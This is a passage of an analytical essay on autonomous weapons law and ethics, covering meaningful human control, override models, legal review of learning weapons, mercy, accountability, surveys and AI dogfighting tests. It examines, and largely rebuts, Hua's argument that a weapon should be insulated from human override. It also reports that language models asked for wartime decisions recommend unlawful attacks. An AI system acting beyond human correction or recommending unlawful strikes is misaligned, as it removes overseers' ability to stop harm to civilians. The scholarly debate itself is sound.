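Peter Margulies's standard, which Hua describes, is less strict. The weapon must request human review in riskier settings, such as towns, and people must be able to override it at any time, but they need not do so if it performs at least as well as they would. When decisions must be made in seconds, prior approval may not be feasible, and the law requires only feasible precautions. Margulies also holds that whether human input protects civilians or adds to their risk is "an empirical question", which makes measurement as important as interpreting treaties. One difficulty is that the weapon must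 recognise when it is in a risky setting, and it will not request review if it has mistaken a market for a depot.

Alan Schuller does not require that people be able to intervene. In a 2017 article, which Hua largely endorses, he argues that nobody has to approve or watch an attack if people can reasonably predict that the weapon will comply with the law. Just Security's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Decision to Kill*, which draws on a research project at the US Naval War College, makes the same argument about an imaginary unmanned submarine that spends months without human contact while learning to identify warships more accurately. On this view the submarine decides nothing, because people made the decision when they gave it a goal and some latitude. They break the law if they give it powers that stop them from predicting "the death and destruction it will inflict".

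Schuller chose "reasonable" because near-certainty is unattainable, while a lower standard would invite operators to blame their computers. But the word could apply to the weapon's average record or to each attack. A tester may be able to predict that a weapon will choose lawfully 995 times in 1,000 without knowing which five choices will be unlawful. That might satisfy Schuller, but it would not satisfy Roff and Moyes, who require the commander to judge each individual attack.

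In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, partly agrees with Schuller. DiNapoli compares four earlier definitions of meaningful human control and finds that three require an ability to intervene, a requirement DiNapoli considers too narrow and at odds with the practice of states that already use autonomous defences. In DiNapoli's own definition, control is generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. DiNapoli argues that control without understanding can be an illusion. A gun that fires at anything fast on its radar easily meets the requirement of understanding, but a deep network whose scores nobody can explain may not.

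Hua accepts Schuller's test as a minimum and adds a duty to do better where feasible, called "optimal predictability". Hua starts from military necessity, which rules out harm beyond what is needed to weaken the enemy. Article 57 already requires attackers to prefer the means and the target that endanger civilians least. The law gives human commanders some leeway because searching for the best option during combat is often impractical and may put their own soldiers at risk. Hua argues that the law requires more of a machine that already calculates the likely results of many possible actions, because it can search for the most lawful one with very little extra computation.

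This is a good argument for making machines search harder, but it is incomplete. A weapon programmed only to maximise its chance of complying with the law would never fire, so Hua has it choose among ways of pursuing a military objective. Someone still has to decide how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies. The argument also counts only the resources needed for the search, which are small. Finding out how many people are in each building may take far more. Hua's evidence that machines could weigh legal and moral rules is a system that gave coherent answers to some questions in bioethics, but coherent answers can still be wrong.

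The standards lead to different results for a fast defence at sea and a search for rocket lorries in a town.

| Standard | Ship defending itself against a swarm of drones | Weapon hunting lorries in a town |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack (Roff and Moyes) | One order may cover the whole defence, if it counts as one attack | A person must order each new attack |
| Power to override (Margulies) | The weapon may fire without waiting, but someone must be able to stop it | The weapon should request review before it strikes |
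| Reasonable predictability (Schuller) | Testing beforehand may be enough | Testing may be enough, but compliance is much harder to predict |
| Optimal predictability (Hua) | As for Schuller, and the weapon must seek the most lawful option where feasible | The same, with no override if people would make the results worse |

### Target X and target Y

Hua bases the case against an override on an example in which a future learning weapon plans a strike on target X that would cause ten civilian casualties. A supervisor rejects X and strikes target Y, which looks more clearly lawful because the scene resembles a familiar pattern, though some facts differ. Hua concludes that the duty of constant care would require the army to insulate the weapon from human control.

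As printed, the example contradicts its own conclusion. In it, Y causes "less than ten" civilian casualties, so the supervisor's override spared civilians. The argument works only if Y causes more than ten, perhaps 15, which is presumably what Hua meant.

Even with that correction, the example shows only that an override can do harm, because Hua assumes that the machine is right. In another case, the machine's target X might be a wedding party, and the same supervisor might be the only one to notice. An army choosing a general policy needs to know how often overrides cause harm and how often they prevent it.

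The supervisor in the example also lacks information that the machine has. If the screen had shown 10 expected casualties for X and 15 for Y, the officer might well have left X alone. Hua doubts that explanations from learning systems will help much, since they simplify and take time to read. That objection is fair for an account of how a network reached its answer, but an officer can read two numbers in a second. The officer would then be trusting the machine's estimates but would still choose between X and Y.

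A supervisor can err by accepting a bad decision (automation bias) or by rejecting a good one because it looks strange, which Hua calls "reverse automation bias". Schuller's standard, as Hua points out, accounts for the unpredictability of the battlefield but not of the supervisor. Hua usefully concludes that developers should test a weapon with many different operators in each battlefield scenario, as well as in different weather and terrain.

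### When supervision helps

A simple model can show when Hua's conclusion would hold. It needs four quantities:

- *m* is the share of the machine's decisions that would lead to a wrongful strike.
- *c* is the share of those errors that the supervisor catches.
- *v* is the share of the machine's sound decisions that the supervisor overturns.
- *h* is the share of those overturned decisions that the supervisor replaces with a wrongful strike.

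For each decision, supervision prevents *m* × *c* wrongful strikes and adds (1 − *m*) × *v* × *h*. It therefore reduces wrongful strikes only if

*m* × *c* > (1 − *m*) × *v* × *h*

The figures below are invented for illustration. In both columns, the supervisor overturns 2 percent of sound decisions and replaces half of those with wrongful strikes.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Weaker machine (*m* = 5%, *c* = 60%) | Stronger machine (*m* = 0.5%, *c* = 40%) |
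|---|---|---|
| Wrongful strikes without a supervisor | 50 | 5 |
| Wrongful strikes prevented | 30 | 2 |
| Sound decisions overturned | 19 | About 20 |
| Wrongful strikes added | 9.5 | About 10 |
| Wrongful strikes with a supervisor | 20.5 fewer, or 29.5 | About 8 more, or 13 |

If the stronger machine's errors are subtler and its long success has made the supervisor less watchful, the supervisor catches a smaller share of those errors. Later sections cover experiments that measured automation bias.

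Supervision prevents far more harm than it causes with the weaker machine, but Hua is right about the stronger one, where the supervisor more than doubles the number of wrongful strikes. With *c* at 40 percent, supervision does more harm than good once the machine's error rate falls below about 2.4 percent. The result is just as sensitive to how often the supervisor overturns sound decisions. With the stronger machine, a supervisor who overturned only four in 1,000, instead of 20, would add about as many wrongful strikes as they prevented. On these figures, better training could achieve as much as removing the override.

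The model also counts all wrongful strikes equally, though some do far more harm than others. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, argue that learning systems are prone to catastrophic mistakes that a person "would easily detect and avoid". If the two errors that the supervisor catches would have hit a crowded bus and a hospital, and the ten that the supervisor adds cause one casualty each, supervision saves many lives while increasing the number of wrongful strikes. Testing would have to show whether machine errors follow this pattern, but people do have the best chance of catching errors that look absurd to them.

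The error rate can also change. Suppose that snow or new camouflage pushes the stronger machine's error rate up to 20 percent in some weeks, while the supervisor's figures stay the same. In those weeks supervision prevents 80 wrongful strikes per 1,000 decisions and adds eight. If about one week in ten were like this, the benefit would make up for the harm that the supervisor does in the other nine. A supervisor is therefore partly insurance against an unexpected rise in the error rate, and an average taken from good weeks leaves out most of that insurance's value.

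### Veto and substitution

In Hua's example, the supervisor stops the strike on X and orders one on Y, and all the extra civilian harm comes from the strike on Y. A supervisor who can only veto strikes cannot replace a sound decision with a wrongful one, so *h* is zero and supervision can only reduce the number of wrongful strikes. The direct drawback is the loss of about 19 or 20 lawful strikes per 1,000 decisions.

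Those lost strikes can still hurt civilians indirectly. A rocket crew that survives may shell a town the next morning. An army that misses its chance to hit a lorry on an open road may attack it later among houses, or with a larger bomb. For the weaker machine, the veto prevents 30 wrongful strikes and loses 19 lawful ones, so each lost strike would have to lead, on average, to about one and a half times the harm of a wrongful strike to cancel the benefit. For the stronger machine, the veto prevents two wrongful strikes and loses 20 lawful ones, so the benefit disappears if one lost strike in ten leads to as much harm as a wrongful strike.

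How much harm a wrong veto does depends on the target. If a supervisor wrongly vetoes a strike on a lorry, the army can often find the lorry again the next night, so little is lost. But if a supervisor wrongly stops an interceptor, the incoming missile lands, which may be disastrous.

The law also treats the two kinds of harm differently. Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel an unlawful attack, but not to carry out a lawful one. If an attacker cancels a lawful attack and the enemy's rockets then hit a town, that strike is the enemy's act. This distinction will be little comfort to a commander responsible for the town, and an honest comparison of weapons should count the people killed there. But the distinction is a reason for lawyers to worry less about vetoes than about substitutions.

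A veto alone does not fully meet the duty in Article 57(3) to choose, between two similar targets, the one whose attack would endanger civilians less. An army could meet it by letting the supervisor propose a different target, subject to the same checks as the machine's. If the supervisor proposes Y, and the software estimates 15 casualties against 10 for X, a second officer has to agree before anyone strikes Y. These checks would take time, but an army hunting lorries often has enough. They would preserve human control in Hua's example, so the example does not justify preventing people from intervening in the weapon's decisions.

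Amoroso and Tamburrini would also vary human control with the mission. They rank five arrangements, from a person who selects every target to a weapon that needs no one after launch. By default, a person should choose the targets, with or without software suggestions, but states could agree on exceptions. For fixed targets that people have already picked, the machine could make the selection and a person approve it. To defend a ship or base, a supervisor with a veto might be enough. They would never accept the fifth arrangement, in which nobody can intervene.

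Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that learned decision-making makes a weapon less predictable and so calls for more human control. Hua argues instead that learning may make the weapon so much better than people that human control does harm. Both could be right about different weapons. The model suggests that we can tell which view fits a given weapon by measuring the errors of the machine and of its supervisor in the setting where the army means to use them.

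### Proving that the machine is better

That measurement is difficult even for simple identification. To be 95 percent confident that a weapon's error rate is below 0.5 percent, a tester needs about 600 trials with no errors, or about 950 with one error. The trials also have to resemble the war in which the army will use the weapon, because 600 correct decisions on a desert range are weak evidence of how it will perform in a town in winter.

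In a staged trial, testers know which lorry carries rockets because they loaded it, but in combat they often don't know what a lorry is carrying. If a drone's camera did not show a family in the cellar before a strike, it may not show their bodies afterwards, and the strike will then be recorded as a success. Even in a trial, testers have no set of correct answers for checking judgements of proportionality.

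A supervisor's mistakes are also hard to detect in combat. When an officer overturns the machine's decision to strike, the strike never happens, and usually nobody learns whether it would have been lawful. This makes *v* and *h* hard to measure outside a simulator. An army that looked only at its combat records might conclude that its supervisors were excellent or useless without much evidence for either.

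The result also depends on whom the machine is compared with, since a hurried, exhausted officer is much easier to outperform than a rested team. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that testers should ask whether a system is reliable for a given task when a particular user operates it, rather than whether it is reliable in general. To settle Margulies's empirical question, testers would have to compare the machine alone, a competent team alone and the two together, on the same cases. If the machine alone does best at finding radars in a desert, that result gives its army no grounds for removing the supervisor in a town.

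### Legal review of a weapon that keeps learning

The legal review under Article 36 must determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". If a weapon's model is frozen, reviewers can examine the version that soldiers will use and approve it for certain targets and places.

Reviewers of a weapon that keeps learning in the field face the testing problem that Lundgren and Wood think is almost insurmountable. Just Security takes a more hopeful view, suggesting that a land mine, for example, could become more lawful by learning to identify military targets more reliably.

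Whether a weapon's legal approval remains meaningful depends largely on what its learning component can change. Reviewers could approve a mine whose fixed software fires only at heavy tracked vehicles and whose learning component can hold fire but never order it. However badly the component learned, the mine could not attack anything outside the approved class. It might let tanks pass, which is a military problem. If the learning component could add new kinds of target, the original approval would be almost no guide to what the mine would attack a month later.

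Most weapons fall between these two cases. A learning drone might keep to a fixed area and flying time and carry a small warhead, while learning to recognise rocket lorries differently. Schuller notes that designers can limit a weapon's destructive potential through its hardware and programming. Reviewers can certify these limits if the learning software cannot rewrite them. Such limits may be enough in an area without civilians, but not in a town.

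Another option is to let the weapon collect data in the field but freeze its behaviour until engineers have retrained and retested it, so that each update gets its own review. The weapon would then adapt more slowly, and an enemy who changes camouflage every week would stay ahead of a review that takes a month. Automated tests could shorten the delay for small updates. Still, a state that skips the review does not know its weapon's error rate, so it would find it hard to claim that the weapon is reasonably predictable, let alone better than a person.

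The treaty does not say when a modified weapon becomes a new one. According to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), the prevailing view among states is that existing law governs military AI throughout its life cycle. On that view, a weapon's compliance would remain the army's concern after adoption, but Article 36 sets no timetable for repeat reviews. The British organisation Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, reported that some campaigners and a few states doubted whether better national reviews were the best response to autonomous weapons. One reason for doubt is that states review their own weapons, and DiNapoli counts the United States among only a few that do so formally.

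Software that recommends targets may get no legal review. DiNapoli describes three systems that the US military tested in 2020. One combined data from many sources, another recognised threats and produced their coordinates, and the third matched the targets with weapons. None was itself a weapon, so the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons did not cover them, and formal weapons reviews would probably have missed them too. Together they performed most of the steps in choosing a target. If the officer at the end merely approves the result, a learning system has in effect selected the target, and that system has had less legal scrutiny than the missile.

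### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose to replace the idea of control, which they argue assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them closely. In their view, the human role should shift towards command as robots become more capable. A commander sets the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, then lets the subordinate decide how to achieve that outcome.

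Hepworth and colleagues take mission command as their model. It goes back some 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy. It lets a lieutenant whose radio has failed act without waiting for orders, because the lieutenant knows what the commander wants. Their version draws on several of its principles, including mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative. They concede that machines meet a number of these only in some contexts.

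The proposal has an advantage over constant supervision. A general doesn't approve every shot that a company fires, and would do so less well than the company's officers. If a weapon were as capable as those officers, treating it as a subordinate would make more sense than having someone watch each decision, ready to stop it. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, similarly argues that people can use fully autonomous systems in a controlled way, and remain responsible for them, if the systems extend the user's will.

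But commanders still need to know how a subordinate will behave. Hepworth and colleagues draw on Australian military doctrine, which holds that trust depends on competence in the assigned task. Commanders judge a lieutenant's competence from training, past conduct and shared human experience. To judge a learning weapon, they need tests and reviews that are very hard to carry out. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) points out that commanders often lack the technical expertise to anticipate how an autonomous weapon will behave in combat. This also makes it harder to assign blame when something goes wrong, a problem discussed under the moral argument.

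A lieutenant can also refuse an unlawful order, or see that a lawful one no longer serves its purpose. In the earlier bridge example, a good officer who heard about the ceasefire talks would radio back to ask whether the order still stood. If a weapon can't do the same, a commander who gives it only a purpose and a level of risk has approved a mission in advance. Roff and Moyes would say that nobody has yet judged the attack.

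## Moral argument: what is lost if a machine follows the law better than a soldier?

If engineers overcame these difficulties and built a weapon that broke the law of war less often than a good soldier does, Hua would take that as a reason to stop supervisors from overriding it. Some moral objections would remain, because they do not depend on the machine making mistakes.

### The freedom not to shoot

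During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He wrote that he was a poor shot, but that he also held back partly because of the trousers, since a man holding up his trousers is "visibly a fellow-creature". The soldier was a lawful target because he had not surrendered and was not out of action.

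The philosopher Michael Walzer retells the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, and Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, build an argument on it. The two law professors accept, for the sake of argument, that machines might follow the rules better than people. Their reasoning then goes like this:

1. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them.
2. A soldier, or anyone above him in the chain of command, can therefore decline to attack, whether from pity, from principle or on a whim.
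3. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever meets its criteria, so it uses force to the full extent that the law allows, every time.
4. Replacing soldiers with such weapons therefore removes a restraint on killing, even if the weapons never break a rule.

A weapon could obey the law better than soldiers do and still kill more people. In an invented example, soldiers and machines each have 1,000 enemy fighters in their sights, all lawful targets, and both also kill some civilians unlawfully.

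| | Soldiers | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy fighters killed | 950 | 1,000 |
| Enemy fighters spared | 50 | 0 |
| Civilians killed unlawfully | 20 | 5 |
| Total deaths | 970 | 1,005 |

The machines commit a quarter as many unlawful killings but cause 35 more deaths overall. They have the better record only if a civilian's death counts more than about 3.3 times as much as a fighter's. Fighters' lives do not count under the proportionality rule, so a purely legal comparison would leave out the 50 fighters the soldiers spared.

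The table also leaves out what those 50 men do next. At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring weather and had not noticed that he was exposed. They talked it over and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because his friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. Heller uses the case against the argument from mercy, on the grounds that soldiers cannot know what a spared enemy will do later and that an army that spared too many would lose the war, perhaps to an aggressor. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks soldiers should usually hold fire, but Shany and Shereshevsky need only the weaker claim that somebody should be able to hold fire.

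Heller also doubts that mercy is common, and writes that nearly 90 percent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it. But the statistic behind this claim, from the Vietnam War, is the share of soldiers who shot at the enemy. A soldier who shoots in most fights may still let some men go, so the figure is weak evidence of how many enemies soldiers spare.

### Can an army program mercy, or order it?

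An army could program restraint into a weapon, for example by forbidding attacks on any fighter who is unarmed and running away. Such a rule might have protected Orwell's runner from a less sympathetic marksman. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that programmed restraint would weaken their argument, though they see few signs that states plan to build it. They add that a machine made to imitate human restraint might also imitate human vengefulness. An enemy who learned the rule could exploit it by sending unarmed men to carry ammunition, whereas one soldier's mercy is too unpredictable to rely on.

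Shany and Shereshevsky could still make a weaker objection, that programmed mercy follows a script, so nobody chooses anything at the moment of the attack. But a programmer could make the weapon spare one lawful target in 20 at random. The outcome of each encounter would then be uncertain, and the target would have some reason to hope, but hardly anyone would think the random numbers had made the war more humane. Orwell's reason for holding fire was presumably what mattered in his case. If the reason matters, though, the argument depends on compassion after all, which they wanted to avoid because critics reply that soldiers also feel anger and cruelty.

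A commander can also order restraint. The law permits these attacks but doesn't require them, so a commander could limit a weapon to vehicles and heavy guns and spare soldiers on foot. Step 3 of the argument therefore describes how an army might set up its weapons, but machines don't have to be set up that way. However, a commander has to think of each exception in advance, and no order would have made one for a soldier holding up his trousers.

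Heller sees an advantage in deciding early, because the people who program and activate a weapon have time to reason, while soldiers decide under fire, often exhausted and afraid. Heller therefore prefers human approval before the battle to human control during it. People would approve the kind of target and the weapon's competence, which the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". This may well reduce mistakes, but it does nothing for mercy, because planners who are far enough from the battle to avoid panic are also too far away to see the man they might have pitied.

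One reply is that soldiers sometimes show more mercy than the law requires and sometimes break it. Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls anger, but that decades of psychological research show no such person exists. Compassion also cannot prevent honest mistakes, and Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Many other killings are deliberate. In 2023 the Early Warning Project, which tracks mass killing, listed 20 conflicts in which attackers were intentionally killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

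Human soldiers can refuse a criminal order. Heller answers that software could too, if engineers programmed it never to attack anyone it identified as a civilian. Arkin's design would require two-key permission to change such rules. That would stop a rogue officer, but a government planning a massacre could build the weapons without this safeguard, and it would no longer need thousands of soldiers to take part.

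Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a machine could perform so much better than people that its advantages would outweigh their objection. Heller quotes three philosophers, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who give the example of a weapon that cuts civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000. Few people would reject that weapon to preserve the chance of mercy, but a cut from 10,000 to 9,900 would be a much harder case. Shany and Shereshevsky set no threshold, but they want the state to show in the weapon's legal review that the improvement is large enough to make up for what the weapon removes.

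They do not extend the argument to software that only recommends targets, since the officer who approves a strike can still refuse. They consider this formal ability enough because courts also hold soldiers responsible for choices made under heavy pressure. That seems too generous, because an officer with 20 seconds and a number on a screen may have enough choice to deserve blame but no chance to notice the trousers. An army that shows its officers only scores and coordinates could lose as much mercy as one that uses autonomous weapons.

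### Does it matter to the victim who decided?

Saxon's dignity argument concerned the people who hand their reasoning over to a machine, but other writers focus on the person the machine kills. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that an autonomous weapon reduces its target to an object and leaves the target nobody on the other side whose humanity they could appeal to.

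The UN Human Rights Committee took up the issue in 2019, when both Heyns and Shany were members. Its General Comment 36, on the right to life, advises states not to develop and use autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" until they have established that such use would be lawful. It leaves open whether any such use would be lawful. Shany and Shereshevsky think human rights law supports a duty of human control better than the law of war does, but they admit that lawyers have almost never applied human rights law to targeting in battle.

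Heller objects that a person about to die from a missile usually cannot tell whether a human or a machine chose the target, and armies will probably use drones that can switch between remote and autonomous control. Some people might prefer to be killed by a machine, because it does not hate them and is more likely to kill them quickly. A human killer who ignores their pleas could make their last moments worse.

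This is a good reason to doubt that the victims of machines suffer more, but people can be wronged without knowing it. Suppose a judge secretly decides a sentence by tossing a coin and happens to impose the one a careful judge would have chosen. The prisoner never finds out and is no worse off, yet most people would think the judge had wronged him. A defender of the dignity argument can say that someone killed by a machine is wronged in the same way.

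But a court must consider each prisoner individually, whereas the law of war, on the traditional view, lets an army kill enemy fighters simply because they are enemy fighters. Heller points out that weapons have long attacked whole classes of target. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks any submarine within range, and the CAPTOR mine of the Cold War fired at any submarine that sounded Soviet. A crew that drops bombs from 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individuals below. If killing people without considering them individually violates their dignity, much of modern warfare already does so.

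Some critics would accept that conclusion. Others could limit the claim to cases where a person would otherwise have looked at the target. Replacing a bomber crew with software loses very little mercy, because the crew cannot see a man's trousers from that height. An infantryman can see them, and so can the pilot of a small drone flying a few metres from the man. On this view, the loss is greatest when an autonomous weapon gets close enough for its camera to show people clearly and nobody is watching the feed.

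Heller concedes that no argument can refute someone who believes that killing by machine is dehumanising and that avoiding it matters more than preventing mistaken deaths. Heller thinks the strongest objection is that democracies will go to war more readily if machines replace their soldiers. Weapons that also spared civilians would make the decision even easier. Heller replies that most weapons of the past century had the same effect. That is true, but the danger remains. If a weapon halved the deaths in each war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half.

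### Who answers for a machine's mistake?

Even a weapon that is better than any soldier will sometimes kill the wrong people. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines make it hard to hold anyone responsible for such errors. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but they cannot foresee or control what a learning machine will do. Society must either ban the machine or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is responsible for its actions. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) and concluded that using them is unethical unless someone can be held responsible for their decisions.

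*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes two camps in the debate that followed. "Fatalists" think nothing can close the gap, while "deflationists" think existing institutions can cope with it.

The commander is the most obvious person to hold responsible. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon remains open to blame for what it does, because they could have left it off. This makes the commander answerable for the launch, but how much blame they deserve depends on what they could have known. Similarly, a driver chooses to start the car but deserves little blame for a crash if well-maintained brakes suddenly fail.

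Criminal law makes a similar distinction. Heller explains that people are guilty of a war crime if they deliberately use an autonomous weapon to commit one, or launch it knowing that a crime is virtually certain to follow. Sometimes recklessness is enough. Critics reply that programmers, testers and officers will all blame one another, but Heller thinks having more people involved can make it more likely that one of them knew about a fault in the weapon. For example, if a weapon mistakes police officers for soldiers, the commander may be innocent, while a programmer who knew the weapon could not tell the uniforms apart may be guilty of aiding the crime.

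Heller accepts that there is a gap in criminal responsibility if nobody foresaw the error. But the same gap exists when a soldier honestly mistakes an ambulance for a tank, because an honest mistake rules out a war crime even if it was grossly negligent. Heller therefore asks whether machines will make such errors more often than soldiers do. The comparison should also include what can be done after an error. The army can retrain a soldier or take him off duty. An investigator can also ask him what he saw, but may learn very little from a weapon that nobody can explain.

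Commanders can also be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. This doctrine fits machines badly. A weapon cannot form the intent that a war crime requires, so there may be no crime for the commander to prevent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a system acting at machine speed may give the commander no warning before it causes harm.

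The state is easier to hold responsible. International law treats the conduct of a state's armed forces as the state's own, so the state is responsible for an unlawful strike whether a soldier or a machine carried it out. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts", in which states would answer for serious harm by autonomous weapons without requiring proof of an individual's guilt. That could bring victims' families compensation, but it would punish nobody. The state also controls most of the evidence. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a government could keep complete records of who was responsible without showing any of them to its own public.

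According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons have affirmed that humans must remain responsible for decisions about using weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This principle does not identify which person is accountable.

The gap widens as a weapon's behaviour becomes harder to foresee, but people can know how likely an error is even when they cannot predict the particular error. Suppose tests of a frozen weapon find one unlawful attack in 200. An officer who launches it once takes a 0.5 percent risk of an unlawful attack. Over 1,000 attacks, the chance of at least one unlawful attack is 1 − 0.995<sup>1000</sup>, or more than 99 percent, so the general who orders the campaign can be almost certain that the weapon will attack someone unlawfully. That alone does not make the general a criminal, since anyone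 who sends 10,000 soldiers to war can be equally sure that some will do wrong. But someone decided to accept the weapon's error rate and can be asked to defend that decision.

If a weapon keeps learning in the field, its tested error rate soon goes out of date. Heller argues that operators cannot plead ignorance if they go on using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably. This argument works well for a weapon that has stopped learning, because its faults tend to recur. If the weights have changed, an earlier failure may be of little use in predicting the next one, and the commander can be genuinely surprised each time. A weapon may also make 50 attacks before anyone has reviewed the first. States could close part of this gap in accountability by making it an offence to field a weapon without adequate testing. Prosecutors would then have to prove that the launch was negligent, but not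 that someone foresaw the particular strike.

### Testing the appeal to public conscience

The Martens Clause is the passage in the 1907 preamble on the laws of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience. Shany and Shereshevsky think it could support a requirement of human control, since no treaty rule clearly settles the matter, but they note that lawyers dispute how much legal force the clause has. They also see a risk that if humanitarian lawyers rely on a principle as broad as humanity to derive new duties, military lawyers may use necessity to derive new permissions.

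Surveys can show whether the public objects. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports on an online survey that the polling company Ipsos conducted between January and March 2026 with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, three lethal and three non-lethal, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Within each group of three, the uses differed in how independently the software acted. Respondents also rated their agreement with statements about autonomous weapons from 1 to 7. The table gives the average answers to three of the questions.

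| Country | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
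| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The autonomous lethal system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, so unease about it extends beyond campaigners and the West. But its average score fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. Respondents also agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. If their answers are taken literally, many endorsed this rule and also approved of a system that would break it.

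The wording may explain some of this. The question described a defensive system and "enemy units", which might suggest tanks more than people, and people can easily agree with a general statement about life and death. The averages probably also overstate support, because principled opponents of lethal autonomy were more likely than others to leave all six uses unrated. The share of people who said they could not assess any of the six ranged from 6.6 percent in China to 28.5 percent in France.

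The belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support for the autonomous lethal system. In the statistical model, it was about four times as strong a predictor as principled opposition to lethal autonomy, which predicted less support. People who saw greater risks in AI were also somewhat more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because its rivals will have it. These answers therefore look less like settled moral convictions, since attitudes that depend on what people expect from AI in general could change as they use it more.

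Respondents were not told whether the machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, so the survey cannot show how many people would still say "never" if human control led to more civilian deaths. Earlier research by Horowitz and Maxey, which Jungherr and colleagues cite, found that some opposition rests on moral principle and some depends on results. The survey also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of war with these technologies.

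A survey can show governments whether a new rule would have public support, but even a perfect one could not establish that a weapon is unlawful or wrong, because a majority can approve of something cruel. Based on these results, a treaty that required human control over killing would probably have public support in all nine countries, but a ban on military AI in general would not, since the average rating for each of the other five uses was above the midpoint in every country.

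## Tests of machines: where they surpass people and where they fail

Hua's case against human override assumes a weapon that chooses targets better than its supervisor does. Published tests measure parts of that ability separately. Machines have beaten champions at fast manoeuvre, and they recognise objects well when conditions resemble their training. Language models asked to make wartime decisions still recommend unlawful attacks, and some do so often.

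### Air combat

In August 2020 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, staged simulated dogfights between software and an experienced F-16 pilot. The software, built by a small company, Heron Systems, won 5–0. It had trained by reinforcement learning over a huge number of simulated fights, and it had advantages that a real fighter would lack. The simulator gave it the enemy aircraft's exact position, and it made head-on gun attacks that air forces forbid in training because of the risk of collision. The dogfights also allowed only guns, although modern fighters mostly use missiles.

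DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries a safety pilot. In its first flights under AI control, it faced simulated enemies with simulated weapons, and DARPA (2023) reported some differences from the simulation results. In September 2023 it manoeuvred against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, in what DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes as the first in-air tests of this kind. The safety pilots never had to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, but officials declined to give Breaking Defense, a trade publication, any specific results. The flights therefore show that software can handle a fighter safely close to another aircraft, but not that it can outfight a human pilot.

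The software also kept changing. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. Each flight may have tested a somewhat different system, so a legal review of such an aircraft would first have to establish which version produced the results.

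### Drone racing

Racing offers better public evidence, because people and software fly the same course and the organisers publish the results. Human racers steer through a series of gates by watching video from the drone's camera. Swift, a system from the University of Zurich, was the first to beat champions at this, winning 15 of 25 races against three of them in 2022. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) notes that Swift used a stereo camera and that its designers needed a motion-tracking system to correct for its sensor errors.

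Software from Delft University of Technology won a drone race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 under stricter conditions. The organisers supplied the drones and the track, allowed only one camera and a motion sensor, and banned outside help with positioning. The course was two laps through 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide. The Delft drone reached about 100 kilometres an hour and knocked out three human world champions in a row. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), where part of the work began, called it the first such win in an international competition.

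The drone finished its first two knockout heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the times listed for its rivals in other heats ranged from about 19 to 24 seconds. The results list no finishing times for its three human opponents in the heats they lost to it, or for the drone in the final. The drone was clearly faster than the people it raced, but winning these heats also depended on not crashing.

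Bahnam and colleagues used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train the drone's controller, a small neural network that receives an estimate of the drone's position and motion and sends commands straight to the motors. The training typically rewarded progress along the course and passing gates, and penalized crashing and turning the camera away from the gates.

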